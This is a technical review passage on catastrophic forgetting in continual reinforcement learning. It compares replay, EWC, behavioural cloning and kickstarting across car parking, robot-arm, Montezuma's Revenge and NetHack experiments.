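A more radical option is to keep goals out of the network. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained only a world model, which doesn't depend on the goal. A separate planner received the current reward function and searched for actions that would score well. After six robot-arm tasks in sequence, an agent with a deep world model that was simply fine-tuned succeeded 25% of the time on average. Retraining that model on all past data raised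 this to 73%. Their method also reached 73%, using a simpler model whose weights they could calculate from running totals of all past data. The six tasks shared the same physical laws, so they never contradicted each other, and the fine-tuned model's low score came from forgetting alone.

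## Parking a car at four angles

Nolle and colleagues tested forgetting on four tasks that differ only in the angle of a parking bay. A simulated car learned to park in a perpendicular bay, then in bays slanted by 25° and 50°, and finally in a parallel one, with 500,000 training steps on each. They used a single policy for all four tasks and trained it with plain fine-tuning in the main experiment.

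The policy could probably tell the bays apart. Pandita (2022) used the same simulator in *Evaluation of Soft Actor Critic in Diverse Parking Environments*, where the car observes its own position, speed and heading, and those of the desired end state. If Nolle and colleagues kept this format, the input included the angle of the bay. Unlike the hidden goals in the four rooms, the tasks would then not contradict each other, and any loss of skill would have to come from the shared weights.

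### PPO, SAC and Drama

PPO is on-policy, so it discards its data after each round of updates. Because its objective is clipped, moving an action's probability beyond a narrow band around its previous value does not improve the objective any further.

SAC is an off-policy algorithm that trains its actor and critic on random samples from a replay buffer and adds a bonus for keeping some randomness in the actions. In the parking study, the buffer held the latest million steps and carried over from one bay to the next.

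Drama is a model-based method that trains a world model to predict the next state and reward, then trains a PPO agent on those predictions. Using Mamba, a network design for sequences, keeps the world model small.

Nolle and colleagues ran PPO and SAC five times each and Drama three times. They tested the policy on 30 parking attempts every 10,000 steps. They chose the reward and the training settings for the perpendicular bay and kept them for the other three, since a designer may not know what tasks will come later.

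### What each algorithm kept

PPO and Drama lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking soon after the switch to the 25° bay, while their success in the new bay rose. SAC kept the skill throughout its training on the 25° bay and began to lose it only around step 1.25 million, halfway through training on the 50° bay.

The two bays may require less similar skills than their appearance suggests, which could explain the surprisingly fast loss under PPO. PPO's forward transfer was 0.058. In this study, forward transfer is the success rate in a new bay just before training on it, minus that of an untrained network, so practice at one angle gave the policy a head start of about 6 percentage points at the next. Pandita found even less transfer with SAC, which learned to park in a perpendicular bay and then crashed in all 30 tests in a slanted one. Most of the approach may be the same, but a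 small error in the final turn is enough to hit the neighboring car.

A single policy can hold all four skills, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the forgetting. In another experiment, Nolle and colleagues trained each algorithm for 2 million steps and picked the bay at random for each attempt, so that each bay got about as much practice as before. All three algorithms reached success rates similar to those of policies trained on one bay at a time, although none was good at parallel parking even when it trained on nothing else.

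### What was left in the buffer

SAC's buffer works as a queue, so once it is full, each new step replaces the oldest one. With a million places and 500,000 steps per bay, its contents follow directly:

| Training step | Bay in training | Perpendicular steps in the buffer | Share of the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | Switch to 25° | 500,000 | 100% |
| 750,000 | 25° | 500,000 | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | Switch to 50° | 500,000 | 50% |
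| 1,250,000 | 50° | 250,000 | 25% |
| 1,500,000 | Switch to parallel | 0 | 0% |
| 2,000,000 | End | 0 | 0% |

Because SAC samples the buffer at random, the last column is also the average share of perpendicular parking in each update. Up to step 1 million, SAC was in effect training on both bays at once. Nolle and colleagues attribute the later decline to the disappearance of the old data, which fits the timing well. Their explanation also means that SAC's apparent robustness depends on when it is tested. At the end of the sequence, half of the buffer still came from the 50° bay, but another 500,000 steps on any new task would have removed all of that data.

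The timing doesn't prove the explanation, however. The buffer starts to lose old data at step 1 million, when training on the 50° bay begins, so the new bay could itself have caused some of the damage. The experiment used only one buffer size, and other sizes would help test the explanation. If it is right, perpendicular parking should start to get worse during training on the 25° bay with a buffer of 500,000 steps, and should be retained through the whole sequence with a buffer of 2 million.

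The share of old data in the buffer can't be the only factor either. When the bays alternated at random, perpendicular parking also made up about a quarter of the buffer, and SAC kept the skill. One likely reason is that the car was still practising in the perpendicular bay. In the sequential run, the buffer held only older policies' attempts at that bay, so if the critic overestimated the value of some other action there, no new attempt could correct the estimate.

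Pandita's dissertation suggests more directly that keeping the old data isn't always enough to prevent forgetting. The car trained for about 125 episodes on perpendicular bays and then 125 on slanted ones, using SAC with hindsight experience replay, which also stores each attempt as if the car's final position had been its goal. Each episode lasted at most 150 steps, so the car took at most 37,500 steps, while the buffer had room for a million. The buffer should therefore still have held all the old data at the end, yet the car crashed in all 15 perpendicular tests and parked in all 15 slanted ones. This evidence is weak because the training was very short and the results appear to come from single runs.

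### SAC without its old data

In *Continual World*, the researchers cleared old data from the buffer before each new task, and SAC forgot nearly everything under plain fine-tuning.

*On-Policy Algorithms for Continual Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)* (Dziarmaga, Arczewski and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with SAC in a similar set-up, on five robot-arm tasks with 20 runs of each. Average forgetting was 76 percentage points for SAC and 27 for PPO, the opposite of the ranking in the parking study. SAC's final success rate over the five tasks was 21%, about what a policy would score if it could do only the last task.

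PPO also had much less skill to forget. Its average success rate just after training on each task, calculated by adding the forgetting back to the final score, was 44%, compared with 98% for SAC. Neither study therefore shows that one of the algorithms is inherently better at preserving skills. If Dziarmaga and colleagues emptied the buffer as *Continual World* does, SAC had no old data to train on and so lacked the advantage it had in the parking study.

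### World models also need old data

Nolle and colleagues found no sign that Drama's world model reduced forgetting. They suggest that the model's knowledge of how a car moves may apply to every bay, while the policy trained inside it remains specific to the current bay. This is plausible, but a policy can also rehearse old tasks inside a world model if the model still represents them and some imagined attempts start from old situations. The paper doesn't report how much old data Drama kept for such rehearsal.

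Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, built such a system from DreamerV2, an earlier world-model agent. Each imagined attempt starts from a stored observation, so data from an old task let the policy practise that task without returning to it. DreamerV2 normally keeps its data in a queue, which causes forgetting once the data from old tasks have been removed. One remedy they tested is reservoir sampling, which keeps a uniform random sample of everything seen so far. Once the buffer is full with n items, the agent stores the t-th item it sees with probability n/t, replacing a stored item chosen at random.

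SAC's million-step buffer in the parking study was a queue, so it ended with 500,000 steps from each of the last two bays and none from the first two. Reservoir sampling would have left about 250,000 steps from each bay.

Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026), in *ARROW*, tested how the choice of stored data affects forgetting when total memory is fixed. They extended DreamerV3, a later version of the same agent, by dividing its memory into two buffers of about 262,000 observations each. One holds a queue of recent experience, and the other holds a reservoir of 512 stretches of play, each 512 steps long. On six Atari games learned in sequence, the extended agent forgot substantially less than DreamerV3 with a single queue of the same total size. Both agents learn from world models, so the difference comes from which experiences they keep.

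In the same experiments, a version of SAC with equal memory forgot little, but only because it never learned to play the games competently.

### The parallel bay

All three algorithms struggled with the parallel bay even when trained on nothing else. Nolle and colleagues trained PPO there for a million steps instead of 500,000, and its success rate still levelled off at around 60%.

Part of the problem was the reward, which fell as the car's heading moved away from the target heading. A car parked neatly but facing the other way would have had to turn 180° to earn the full reward, although either direction is fine for parallel parking. When the researchers changed the reward to accept both directions, the car learned to drive up to the bay and stop beside it. It parked successfully only after they also adjusted the learning rate and used larger batches and more experience per update.

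The main sequence used the original reward, so its last 500,000 steps trained the policy on a task it couldn't learn well. Such training can still overwrite older skills, but a fourth task that the policy could learn might have overwritten more or less of them.

The problem is even greater when the order is reversed. Policies that started with the parallel bay did worse in the other three than policies trained on those bays alone. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, an earlier version of the study that used only PPO, the policy didn't learn to park in any of the four bays when trained in this order. The researchers suspect that the first task biases the network against later ones. It is unclear whether starting with a parallel bay would still have this effect if the policy could learn to park there.

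### EWC on PPO

Since PPO discards its data, Nolle and colleagues tried to protect the policy's skills with EWC, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered to earlier tasks. Their online version keeps one running total of importance values. After each task, it multiplies the old total by a factor γ and adds the new task's values. With γ = 0.5, the perpendicular bay's values have shrunk to a quarter of their original size by the time the car trains on the fourth bay.

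Without EWC, backward transfer was −0.904. Success can't exceed 100%, so the policy kept at most about 10% of its earlier performance on the first three bays. The best result with EWC was −0.764, at γ = 0.5, which means the policy kept at most about 24%. This modest gain is uncertain because the paper gives no spread for the figures, and because a smaller drop can also mean that the policy had learned less to begin with.

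The penalty strength λ had almost no effect on forgetting. Raising it from 0.5 to 10 left backward transfer at about −0.82, but forward transfer fell from 0.067 to 0.031.

The earlier study offers a possible explanation. The researchers mapped the importance values in the network's first layer, where the values were highest. Policies trained on a single bay relied on different weights depending on the bay. A policy that learned the bays in sequence relied on much the same weights for all of them, and these were the weights that mattered for perpendicular parking. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* notes that this could be useful transfer, or that training may favour existing features even when they suit the new task badly. In either case, EWC can do little, because the weights it should protect are the ones that the new bay needs to change.

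EWC can work with PPO in other settings. In Dziarmaga and colleagues' robot tasks, it cut PPO's forgetting from 27 points to about 2. Those policies had learned less, and if they had a separate output head for each task, as in *Continual World*, that would also have helped.

### Replay for an on-policy method

Nolle and colleagues didn't try replay with PPO because they doubt that it suits on-policy algorithms. Older policies produced the stored data, so a gradient computed from those data may not improve the current policy. This concern is valid for a plain policy gradient, but Rolnick and colleagues had already addressed it in 2018 with CLEAR, an actor-critic method that uses a correction called V-trace to account for the stored data coming from older policies.

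For each stored step, the buffer keeps the probabilities that the old policy μ gave to the actions. V-trace compares the probability of the chosen action with the one that the current policy π gives it:

ρ = min(ρ̄, π(a | s) / μ(a | s)).

If the old policy steered left with probability 0.8 and the current one would do so with probability 0.2, the step counts a quarter as much as a fresh one. The cap ρ̄ limits the weight of actions that have become much more likely, since a few enormous weights would make the updates erratic. The critic's target for the state at step s is

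vₛ = V(s) + Σₜ γᵗ⁻ˢ (cₛ · … · cₜ₋₁) ρₜ [rₜ + γV(t + 1) − V(t)],

where γ is the discount factor again, V(t) is the critic's estimate at step t and each c is a ratio like ρ with its own cap. The bracket measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the critic expected. Because the ratios multiply, the later parts of an old attempt count for little if the current policy would have left that path early on.

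This correction works poorly when the policy has already forgotten. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.9 and the current one chooses it with probability 0.01, the ratio is 0.011, so even a very successful stored attempt hardly affects the policy.

CLEAR therefore adds two cloning penalties on stored steps: the KL divergence from the old action probabilities to the current ones, and the squared difference between the critic's old and current value estimates. With two actions, the first penalty pushes the action's logit up in proportion to μ − π, which is 0.89 here. If π falls further, to 0.0001, the push from the stored reward becomes about 100 times weaker, while the push from cloning barely changes. Rolnick and colleagues give the cloning penalty a weight of only 0.01 in the total loss, so it matters most where the policy has drifted furthest.

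They tested the parts of the method on their three maze tasks, in a repeating sequence, and again averaged the scores over all of training:

| Training | Finding objects | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| One network in sequence, no replay | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| CLEAR, half new and half stored data | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
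| CLEAR without cloning | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| CLEAR, three quarters new data | 30.3 | 7.8 | 17.9 |
| CLEAR, stored data only | 31.1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |

Replay with V-trace accounted for most of the improvement, even without cloning. Training only on stored data also prevented forgetting, but it slowed new learning, especially on the task with keys and doors. To test this, Rolnick and colleagues inserted a fourth task at different points in the sequence. When the agent trained only on stored data, it did worse on the fourth task the later that task appeared, because the task made up a smaller share of the buffer. The timing made no difference when half the training data was new.

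SAC has the same disadvantage because it learns only from its replay buffer. In the parking study, only 2% of the steps in the buffer came from the 25° bay 10,000 steps after training switched to it.

CLEAR's buffer can be small relative to the amount of training. Rolnick and colleagues trained for 900 million frames with buffers of 450 million, 50 million and 5 million frames, all filled by reservoir sampling. Some forgetting occurred only with the smallest buffer, which held less than 1% of the experience, possibly because the network overfitted to the few stored examples. Even that buffer is about ten times as large as the memory Alyahya and colleagues used in their experiments, so they left CLEAR out of their comparison.

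These results show that a policy-gradient method can benefit from replay if it corrects for the age of the data, but not how much PPO would retain in the parking tasks. Each experiment had three runs, and the mazes recurred, so the policy also got fresh practice at its old skills.

### A robot that kept its old grasps

In *Never Stop Learning*, Julian, Swanson and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a real robot arm's policy on a mix of old and new data. The arm had learned to pick up objects from about 608,000 attempts, using an off-policy method. The researchers then changed its conditions, for example by moving the gripper 10 cm to one side or giving it transparent bottles, and fine-tuned the policy with up to 800 new attempts. Half of the training examples in fine-tuning came from the old data and half from the new, so with 800 new attempts, each new attempt was used about 760 times as often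 as each old one. Success with the displaced gripper rose from 43% to 98%.

A policy that had learned to grasp opaque objects was then fine-tuned on 75 attempts with transparent ones. Over ten runs, it learned the new task and kept its success with opaque objects, which was measured in simulation. A progressive network, which can't forget because it freezes the old weights, never got above 10% success on the transparent objects with so little data.

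Julian and colleagues report no forgetting on the real arm, even after five changes of conditions in a row, but they give no success rates to support this. Their reported rise from 86% to 98% on ordinary grasping doesn't measure retention, because that policy had trained on additional ordinary grasps. They also don't report how well the policy performed the original task after fine-tuning without the old data, so it is unclear how much of the retention in simulation was due to replay.

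## NetHack, Montezuma's Revenge and a four-stage robot task

In the parking study, the car never went back to the perpendicular bay once training had moved on. Wołczyk and colleagues study new tasks that contain the original one, so the agent returns to it, but only after getting through an unfamiliar part. Their main experiments use the dungeon game NetHack, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and a robot arm that must do four tasks in a row. In all three, plain fine-tuning destroyed much of the original skill before the agent could use it.

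### Close and far states

Wołczyk and colleagues divide the states of the new task into close and far states. The agent visits close states often because they are easy to reach from the starting point. It reaches far states only once it can cope with the close ones. The original skill matters mostly in the far states. Both tasks include these states, but the state overlap is almost zero at the start of fine-tuning because the agent doesn't get that far. If a fully trained agent spent half its time in far states, the overlap measured with its policy could be as high as 0.5.

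In a state coverage gap, the pre-trained policy handles the far states well but has never learned the close ones. In an imperfect cloning gap, the pre-trained policy is a slightly flawed copy of one that can do the whole task. It behaves decently everywhere, but its errors add up, so it rarely reaches the far states. In both cases, training on close states damages the policy's behaviour in far ones, as in the apple game.

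| | NetHack | Montezuma's Revenge | Robot task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained policy | Copy of a rule-based bot | Trained from Room 7 onwards | Trained on the last two stages |
| Close states | First dungeon level | Rooms before Room 7 | First two stages |
| Far states | Deeper levels | Room 7 and later rooms | Last two stages |
| Gap | Imperfect cloning | State coverage | State coverage |
| Fine-tuning algorithm | Asynchronous PPO | PPO with an exploration bonus | SAC |
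| Best protection | Kickstarting | Behavioural cloning | Behavioural cloning |

### Two penalties on different states

Behavioural cloning and kickstarting both add a penalty to the reinforcement-learning loss when the policy drifts from the frozen pre-trained policy π*. They use the same KL divergence, in the same direction:

- behavioural cloning: L(θ) = average of KL(π*(· | s) ‖ π_θ(· | s)) over stored states s from the original task
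- kickstarting: L(θ) = average of KL(π*(· | s) ‖ π_θ(· | s)) over states s that the current policy visits

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of states matters in a state coverage gap. Suppose every state has two actions. The pre-trained policy picks the right one 95% of the time in far states and 5% of the time in close states, where it has never trained. Reversing its preference in a state gives a KL divergence of 0.9 × ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.65. Early in fine-tuning, the agent spends 99% of its steps in close states.

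| Change in the policy | Cloning penalty | Kickstarting penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the right action in close states | 0 | 2.62 |
| Forgets the right action in far states | 2.65 | 0.03 |

Kickstarting's penalty is about 100 times as heavy on the learning that the agent needs as on the forgetting that it should prevent. Wołczyk and colleagues found that kickstarting failed completely on Montezuma's Revenge and the robot task, and they left its results out of their comparisons on those two tasks. The penalty does much less harm in an imperfect cloning gap, because the pre-trained policy already behaves reasonably in close states.

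### Four jobs in one attempt

In the robot task, a simulated arm has to hammer in a nail, push an object to a target, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall. It must finish each stage within 200 steps to move on to the next. Wołczyk and colleagues trained a policy with SAC on the last two stages until it succeeded every time, then fine-tuned it on the whole sequence.

While the arm learned to hammer and push, its success on the two familiar stages collapsed, and recovered only slowly once the arm reached them. Overall, plain fine-tuning performed almost the same as training a new network from scratch. Each stage had its own output head, so the damage came from the shared layers.

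The arm completed all four stages in 80% of attempts with behavioural cloning. If the stages were equally hard and independent, an 80% overall rate would require about 95% success on each. Episodic memory came second and EWC third, both well ahead of plain fine-tuning.

Episodic memory is a form of replay. Before fine-tuning, the researchers used the pre-trained policy to collect 10,000 steps of states, actions and rewards from the familiar stages. They stored these steps in SAC's replay buffer, which holds 100,000, and never let new data overwrite them. The old data therefore stayed at a tenth of the buffer throughout, whereas in the parking study SAC's old data disappeared as the queue filled up.

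Replay's success here is a little surprising, since it did badly on the longer sequences of *Continual World*, also with SAC. Wołczyk and colleagues note the contrast but don't explain it. Replay may have worked on the robot task because the critic had only four stages to learn and all the stored attempts came from a policy that had already mastered its stages.

### Correct actions without success

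A fine-tuned policy can retain part of a task even when its success rate is zero. Wołczyk and colleagues recorded the pre-trained policy's attempts at pushing an object around the wall, then measured how likely the fine-tuned policy was to take the same actions in the same states. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, the success rate was already zero, but the policy still gave high probability to those actions in some of the states. By 500,000 steps, the probabilities had collapsed on all the recorded attempts.

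A task made of several steps can easily produce this result. An arm that reaches the object and could still guide it to the goal will fail every time if it has forgotten how to get past the wall. Scattered errors also add up. If the arm needed 100 correct actions in a row and got each one right with probability 95%, it would succeed in 0.6% of attempts, although an arm that can correct its mistakes would do better. The recorded states also come from the old policy's successful attempts, so an arm that goes wrong early may never reach the states where it would still act correctly.

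Later in fine-tuning, the policy relearned the stage but completed it in a different way, and the probabilities of the old actions didn't return to their original level. The success rate therefore understated what the policy retained at 100,000 steps and overstated how much of the old behaviour survived at the end.

The researchers compared activations in the network's inner layers before and after fine-tuning using centred kernel alignment, which equals 1 when two sets of activations match apart from rotation and scale. The policy's later layers changed more than its early ones. The early layers changed quickly at first, then moved back towards their old activations as the arm relearned the familiar stages. The policy's later layers and the critic didn't recover in this way.

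In another test, the researchers reset the last layer of both the policy and the critic before fine-tuning, so the policy acted at random but kept its learned features. With cloning or EWC, it still learned faster than a new network, though less well than with its last layer intact. Plain fine-tuning took much longer to reach the same performance as cloning and EWC. The learned features therefore help on their own, but the full benefit of pre-training also depends on keeping the learned actions.

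### How long the arm is away

The results depended heavily on where the familiar stages came in the sequence. When they came first, the arm practised them from the start, and plain fine-tuning did as well as the retention methods or slightly better. When they came in the middle, the retention methods helped again, including on the unfamiliar stage that followed, partly because the arm reached that stage sooner.

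The researchers also varied the number of new stages before the familiar ones from one to four. They measured forward transfer on the familiar stages in the same way as *Continual World*. These are the results for pulling out the peg:

| New stages before the familiar ones | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
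| 4 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

On the stage with the wall, the figure fell from 0.18 to zero for plain fine-tuning and from 0.88 to 0.62 for EWC, while cloning stayed above 0.9. The advantage of cloning is clear, but the decline under plain fine-tuning is less certain. With one new stage, the 90% confidence interval for plain fine-tuning runs from 0.01 to 0.46 for the peg and from −0.19 to 0.43 for the wall. Each longer sequence also adds a different job, so the number of new stages and the mix of jobs change together.

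A single new stage removed most of the benefit of pre-training. This suggests that much of the damage happens early, which is consistent with success falling to zero within 100,000 steps.

Wołczyk and colleagues also made the arm first do copies of the familiar stages in which they added a constant to every number in its observations. A constant of 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused partial forgetting, and both 1 and 10 caused total forgetting. With a very small shift, the arm was in effect still practising the original stages. Forgetting didn't decrease for the most different tasks, unlike in some of the linear models, where it peaks at intermediate similarity.

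Networks with two, three or four hidden layers of 256, 512 or 1,024 units each showed no clear link between size and forgetting. Those with three layers recovered the familiar stages fairly quickly, but even their performance on those stages fell to zero first. Behavioural cloning worked at every size. EWC tended to fail with two layers, perhaps because its penalty left such a small network too little freedom to learn.

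The main results also held on a second sequence of four tasks, in which the arm had to place an object on a shelf, push an object back, close a window and close a door. EWC did considerably better on this sequence than on the first, so its ranking depends on the tasks.

### Returning to Room 7

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a temple full of traps, enemies and locked doors, and rewards are rare. Wołczyk and colleagues trained a policy on the part of the game from Room 7 onwards, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from Room 1. They used PPO with random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. The agent receives an exploration bonus where the prediction is poor, mostly on screens it has seldom seen.

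Rewards are so rare that the overall score is a poor measure of how well the agent handles a particular room, so the researchers tested it in Room 7 throughout fine-tuning. An attempt counted as a success if the agent earned a reward, picked up a new item or left by a different exit from the one it had entered. Under plain fine-tuning, the success rate dropped considerably. It began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 again, but never returned to the pre-trained level.

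Behavioural cloning and EWC both kept success in Room 7 close to its original level. On the whole game, cloning, which used more than 500 recorded attempts, learned faster than plain fine-tuning and finished with a higher score. Its advantage appeared at around 20 million steps, when the preserved skill first became useful. EWC also learned faster than plain fine-tuning but levelled off at a lower score, so retaining the original skill didn't guarantee a better result on the new task.

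The researchers repeated the experiment with policies trained from three other rooms onwards. Plain fine-tuning again caused a sharp drop in performance in the starting room, and cloning prevented most of that drop in every case except Room 14. Cloning gave a better overall score than plain fine-tuning for all three rooms, including Room 14.

Plain fine-tuning evidently preserved some general ability to explore. The agent got out of Room 1 quickly, although it had never seen that room, whereas an agent trained from scratch took a long time to learn to escape the first two rooms. Later in training, the agent with cloning visited a wider variety of rooms than the one without it, which spent much of its time in a few, such as Room 9.

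### NetHack

NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game, so a player can't memorise a route and has to learn to fight, find food and explore. Wołczyk and colleagues used one character, the human Monk, and rewarded every increase in the game's score. Early in a game, most points come from killing monsters and reaching new levels.

The NetHack experiments started from a network with 33 million weights. Tuyls and colleagues had trained it in 2023 to copy AutoAscend, the rule-based bot behind the winning entry in a 2021 NetHack competition, using 115 billion steps of the bot's play. The copy scored 5,218 points on average but rarely left the first level, while the bot regularly went deeper.

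Copying the bot's actions hadn't produced a critic, so the researchers first trained one for 500 million steps with the rest of the network frozen. Then they fine-tuned with an asynchronous version of PPO, which plays many games in parallel. They tested the final version of each policy over 1,000 games:

| Policy | Average score | Share of the original score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|---|
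| Before fine-tuning | 5,218 | 100% | Rarely past 1 |
| Trained from scratch | 776 | – | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 12% | 1.02 |
| EWC | 3,976 | 76% | 1.41 |
| Behavioural cloning | 7,610 | 146% | 1.70 |
| Kickstarting | 10,588 | 203% | 2.66 |

After plain fine-tuning to score points, the policy scored an eighth as many as before, fewer than a network trained from scratch. Kickstarting doubled the original score. Scores with kickstarting varied widely between games, some reaching 50,000 and many around 1,000, which the researchers attribute to luck in what the first level contains.

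The lack of data from deeper levels can explain only part of the decline. The original policy rarely left the first level either, so much of its 5,218 points probably came from there, unless a few very deep games raised the average. During plain fine-tuning, the agent practiced constantly on the first level and still got worse. Its average experience level ended at 2.73, compared with 4.07 for the network trained from scratch.

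The researchers also switched off the entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for acting more randomly, in the runs with retention methods. If plain fine-tuning kept this bonus, it may have helped to wear down the copied behaviour. A plain fine-tuning run without the bonus would show how much it contributed. The robot and Montezuma's Revenge experiments are therefore cleaner evidence for the effect of unvisited states.

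According to *Katakomba* (2023), a collection of NetHack data and tools, the bot's median score in recorded games with the human Monk was 11,356. Kickstarting therefore brought the copy to roughly the level of the bot it had copied, though the bot's figure is a median and the copy's is a mean. These scores are modest by human standards. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) describes the winning bot's median across all characters, 5,300, as only just above a beginner's.

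### What happened to Sokoban

One branch of the NetHack dungeon contains Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boulders into pits. Solving it earns no immediate points but gives access to valuable equipment. AutoAscend can solve it, and the copy had learned some of this skill.

The agent seldom reaches Sokoban by itself, so Wołczyk and colleagues had AutoAscend play until it first got there, and then they saved the game. They made 200 of these saves, let each agent continue from them and counted the pits it filled. They did the same for level 4 of the dungeon, but measured the points scored.

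On level 4, kickstarting and behavioural cloning gave consistently better results than plain fine-tuning, and EWC helped for a while. In Sokoban, the agent lost the skill with plain fine-tuning and struggled to keep it with kickstarting, but retained it with cloning. Kickstarting applies its penalty only in states the agent visits, and early in fine-tuning the agent never visited Sokoban. The cloning penalty used about 8,000 of the bot's Monk games, which include the puzzle, so the agent rehearsed it in every round of training.

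The cloning agent preserved the puzzle skill but scored 0.00 on Sokoban in full games, because it rarely went deep enough to find the puzzle. The kickstarting agent scored 0.04. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since kickstarting would keep the agent competent in the states it currently visits and cloning would protect skills that it needs only later.

Kickstarting's higher overall score may not be due to the choice of states alone. The weight of its penalty started at 0.5 and was multiplied by 0.99998 at every training step, so it halved about every 35,000 steps. The cloning penalty had a constant weight of 2. A comparison with equal weights and the same schedule would isolate the effect of the states.

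### Whether the NetHack result still stands

It is unclear whether any policy trained by reinforcement learning has beaten 10,588. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained an agent from scratch for 30 billion steps, using a controller that switched between a behaviour for gaining points and one for restoring health. They report a new state of the art with the Monk for a version that also used rewards derived from a language model. They don't compare it with the kickstarted policy, they plot their scores as curves, and they changed how the agent eats, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

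Other kinds of AI have won NetHack. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra won on 21 September 2026, at its third attempt. It played a dwarven Valkyrie, built its own tools for the game and could consult the source code. In November, *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) presented a search system that finds a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80% of randomly generated games. Neither result involved fine-tuning a policy like the copied one, so neither changes the findings about forgetting.

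### Data, memory and computation

Behavioural cloning and episodic memory need data from the original task, which may no longer be available. Kickstarting and EWC keep a copy of the old network instead. When memory is limited, the choice depends on whether the stored data or the network copy takes up more space.

EWC adds the least computation because the other methods process more examples at each training step. Kickstarting also has to run the old network on every new state it uses, whereas cloning can store the old network's outputs in advance. Episodic memory needs an algorithm with a replay buffer, such as SAC, or a correction like the one in CLEAR.

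Cloning may need very little data. On the robot task, it still worked with 100 stored samples instead of 10,000, although performance on the familiar stages fell further at the start of fine-tuning. In Montezuma's Revenge, larger buffers generally gave better results but made no difference in some settings.

### When the old policy is wrong

A penalty for deviating from the old policy can also preserve its mistakes. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge this and add that it may be hard to tell in which states the old behaviour is worth keeping. Kickstarting, for example, failed on the robot task because it held the arm to the old policy's meaningless behaviour in stages that were not part of that policy's training.

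How much a penalty holds the agent back depends on its weight. Suppose the better of two actions earns 1 point more than the other, but the old policy chooses it only 10% of the time. If the agent maximises its expected reward minus λ times the KL penalty, its best policy is as follows:

| Penalty weight λ | Chance of choosing the better action |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.05 | 96% |
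| 0 | 100% |

A strong, fixed penalty lets the agent improve very little, while one that fades only delays the improvement. The kickstarting schedule in NetHack lowers the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 0.05 in about 115,000 training steps. By then, the agent should have learned enough to reach deeper levels, where new rewards can guide its learning instead of the penalty. The doubled score shows that an agent trained with a retention penalty can still do much better than the old policy.

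Fading the penalty doesn't solve the problem for skills that the agent needs only much later, because if the penalty disappears before the agent reaches Sokoban, nothing protects its Sokoban skill. Reward doesn't show which skills to keep either, since the puzzle looks useless until the agent has its equipment. Wołczyk and colleagues leave how to tell which behaviour is worth keeping and which is worth forgetting to future work.

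### Fine-tuning without the old data

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* that agents can keep the benefits of pre-training without retaining the old data. They start from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy and a critic on a fixed set of recorded experience. The agent then continues learning by acting in the environment. Most methods keep training on the recorded data during this second stage, which is slow and compute-intensive when the dataset is large.

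On a simulated kitchen task, simply dropping the data made two standard offline algorithms, CQL and IQL, fall to almost 0% success at the start of fine-tuning, and they didn't recover. A third, CalQL, which was designed for fine-tuning, recovered but struggled to improve on its original performance. Zhou and colleagues use "forgetting" only for damage that further training can hardly repair, and call a temporary drop "unlearning".

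They traced the damage to the critic by fine-tuning CalQL with 0%, 5%, 10% or 25% old data in each batch. In every case, the critic's error on new data stayed small. Its error on old data grew as the share of old data shrank, and its value estimates on that data diverged.

The estimates also fell too low on new data, through a process that Zhou and colleagues call a downward spiral:

1. Offline training can't test actions that are missing from the dataset, so algorithms such as CQL deliberately give them low values.
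2. Once the agent starts acting, it encounters states and actions outside the dataset, and the critic uses these low values to compute its training targets. If an action's next state is really worth 10 but the critic estimates 4, then with a discount factor of 0.99 and no immediate reward, the target is 3.96 instead of 9.9.
3. Each update passes the error back to earlier states. If the pessimistic algorithm keeps running, it also continues to lower the values of actions that the agent hasn't tried.
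4. By the time the estimates recover, the policy has already followed them away from its old behaviour.

In *Continual World*, forgetting in the critic seemed harmless because the arm doesn't need a critic to act. Here the critic still guides the policy's training, so its errors spread to the policy.

The remedy is Warm-Start RL (WSRL). For the first 5,000 steps, the frozen pre-trained policy acts in the environment and fills an empty replay buffer. WSRL then trains with SAC, starting from the pre-trained policy and critic but without the pessimism. It uses ten critics to limit overestimation and makes four updates for every new step. Zhou and colleagues report that it learned faster and reached higher performance than existing methods, including those that kept the old data.

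They also found that keeping the old data can slow an agent's learning later. CalQL, fine-tuned with its old data, learned more slowly than an agent that started with random weights and had the same data in its replay buffer. The old data protected CalQL at the start, but continued pessimistic training on that data limited what the agent could learn afterwards.

WSRL is consistent with the results of Wołczyk and colleagues, because its warm-up works when the pre-trained policy can already reach the states that matter. In Montezuma's Revenge, a policy pre-trained from Room 7 onwards would probably spend its 5,000 warm-up steps in the first few rooms. The buffer would then contain no data from Room 7, and nothing would stop the policy from forgetting what to do there.

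## Language models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning

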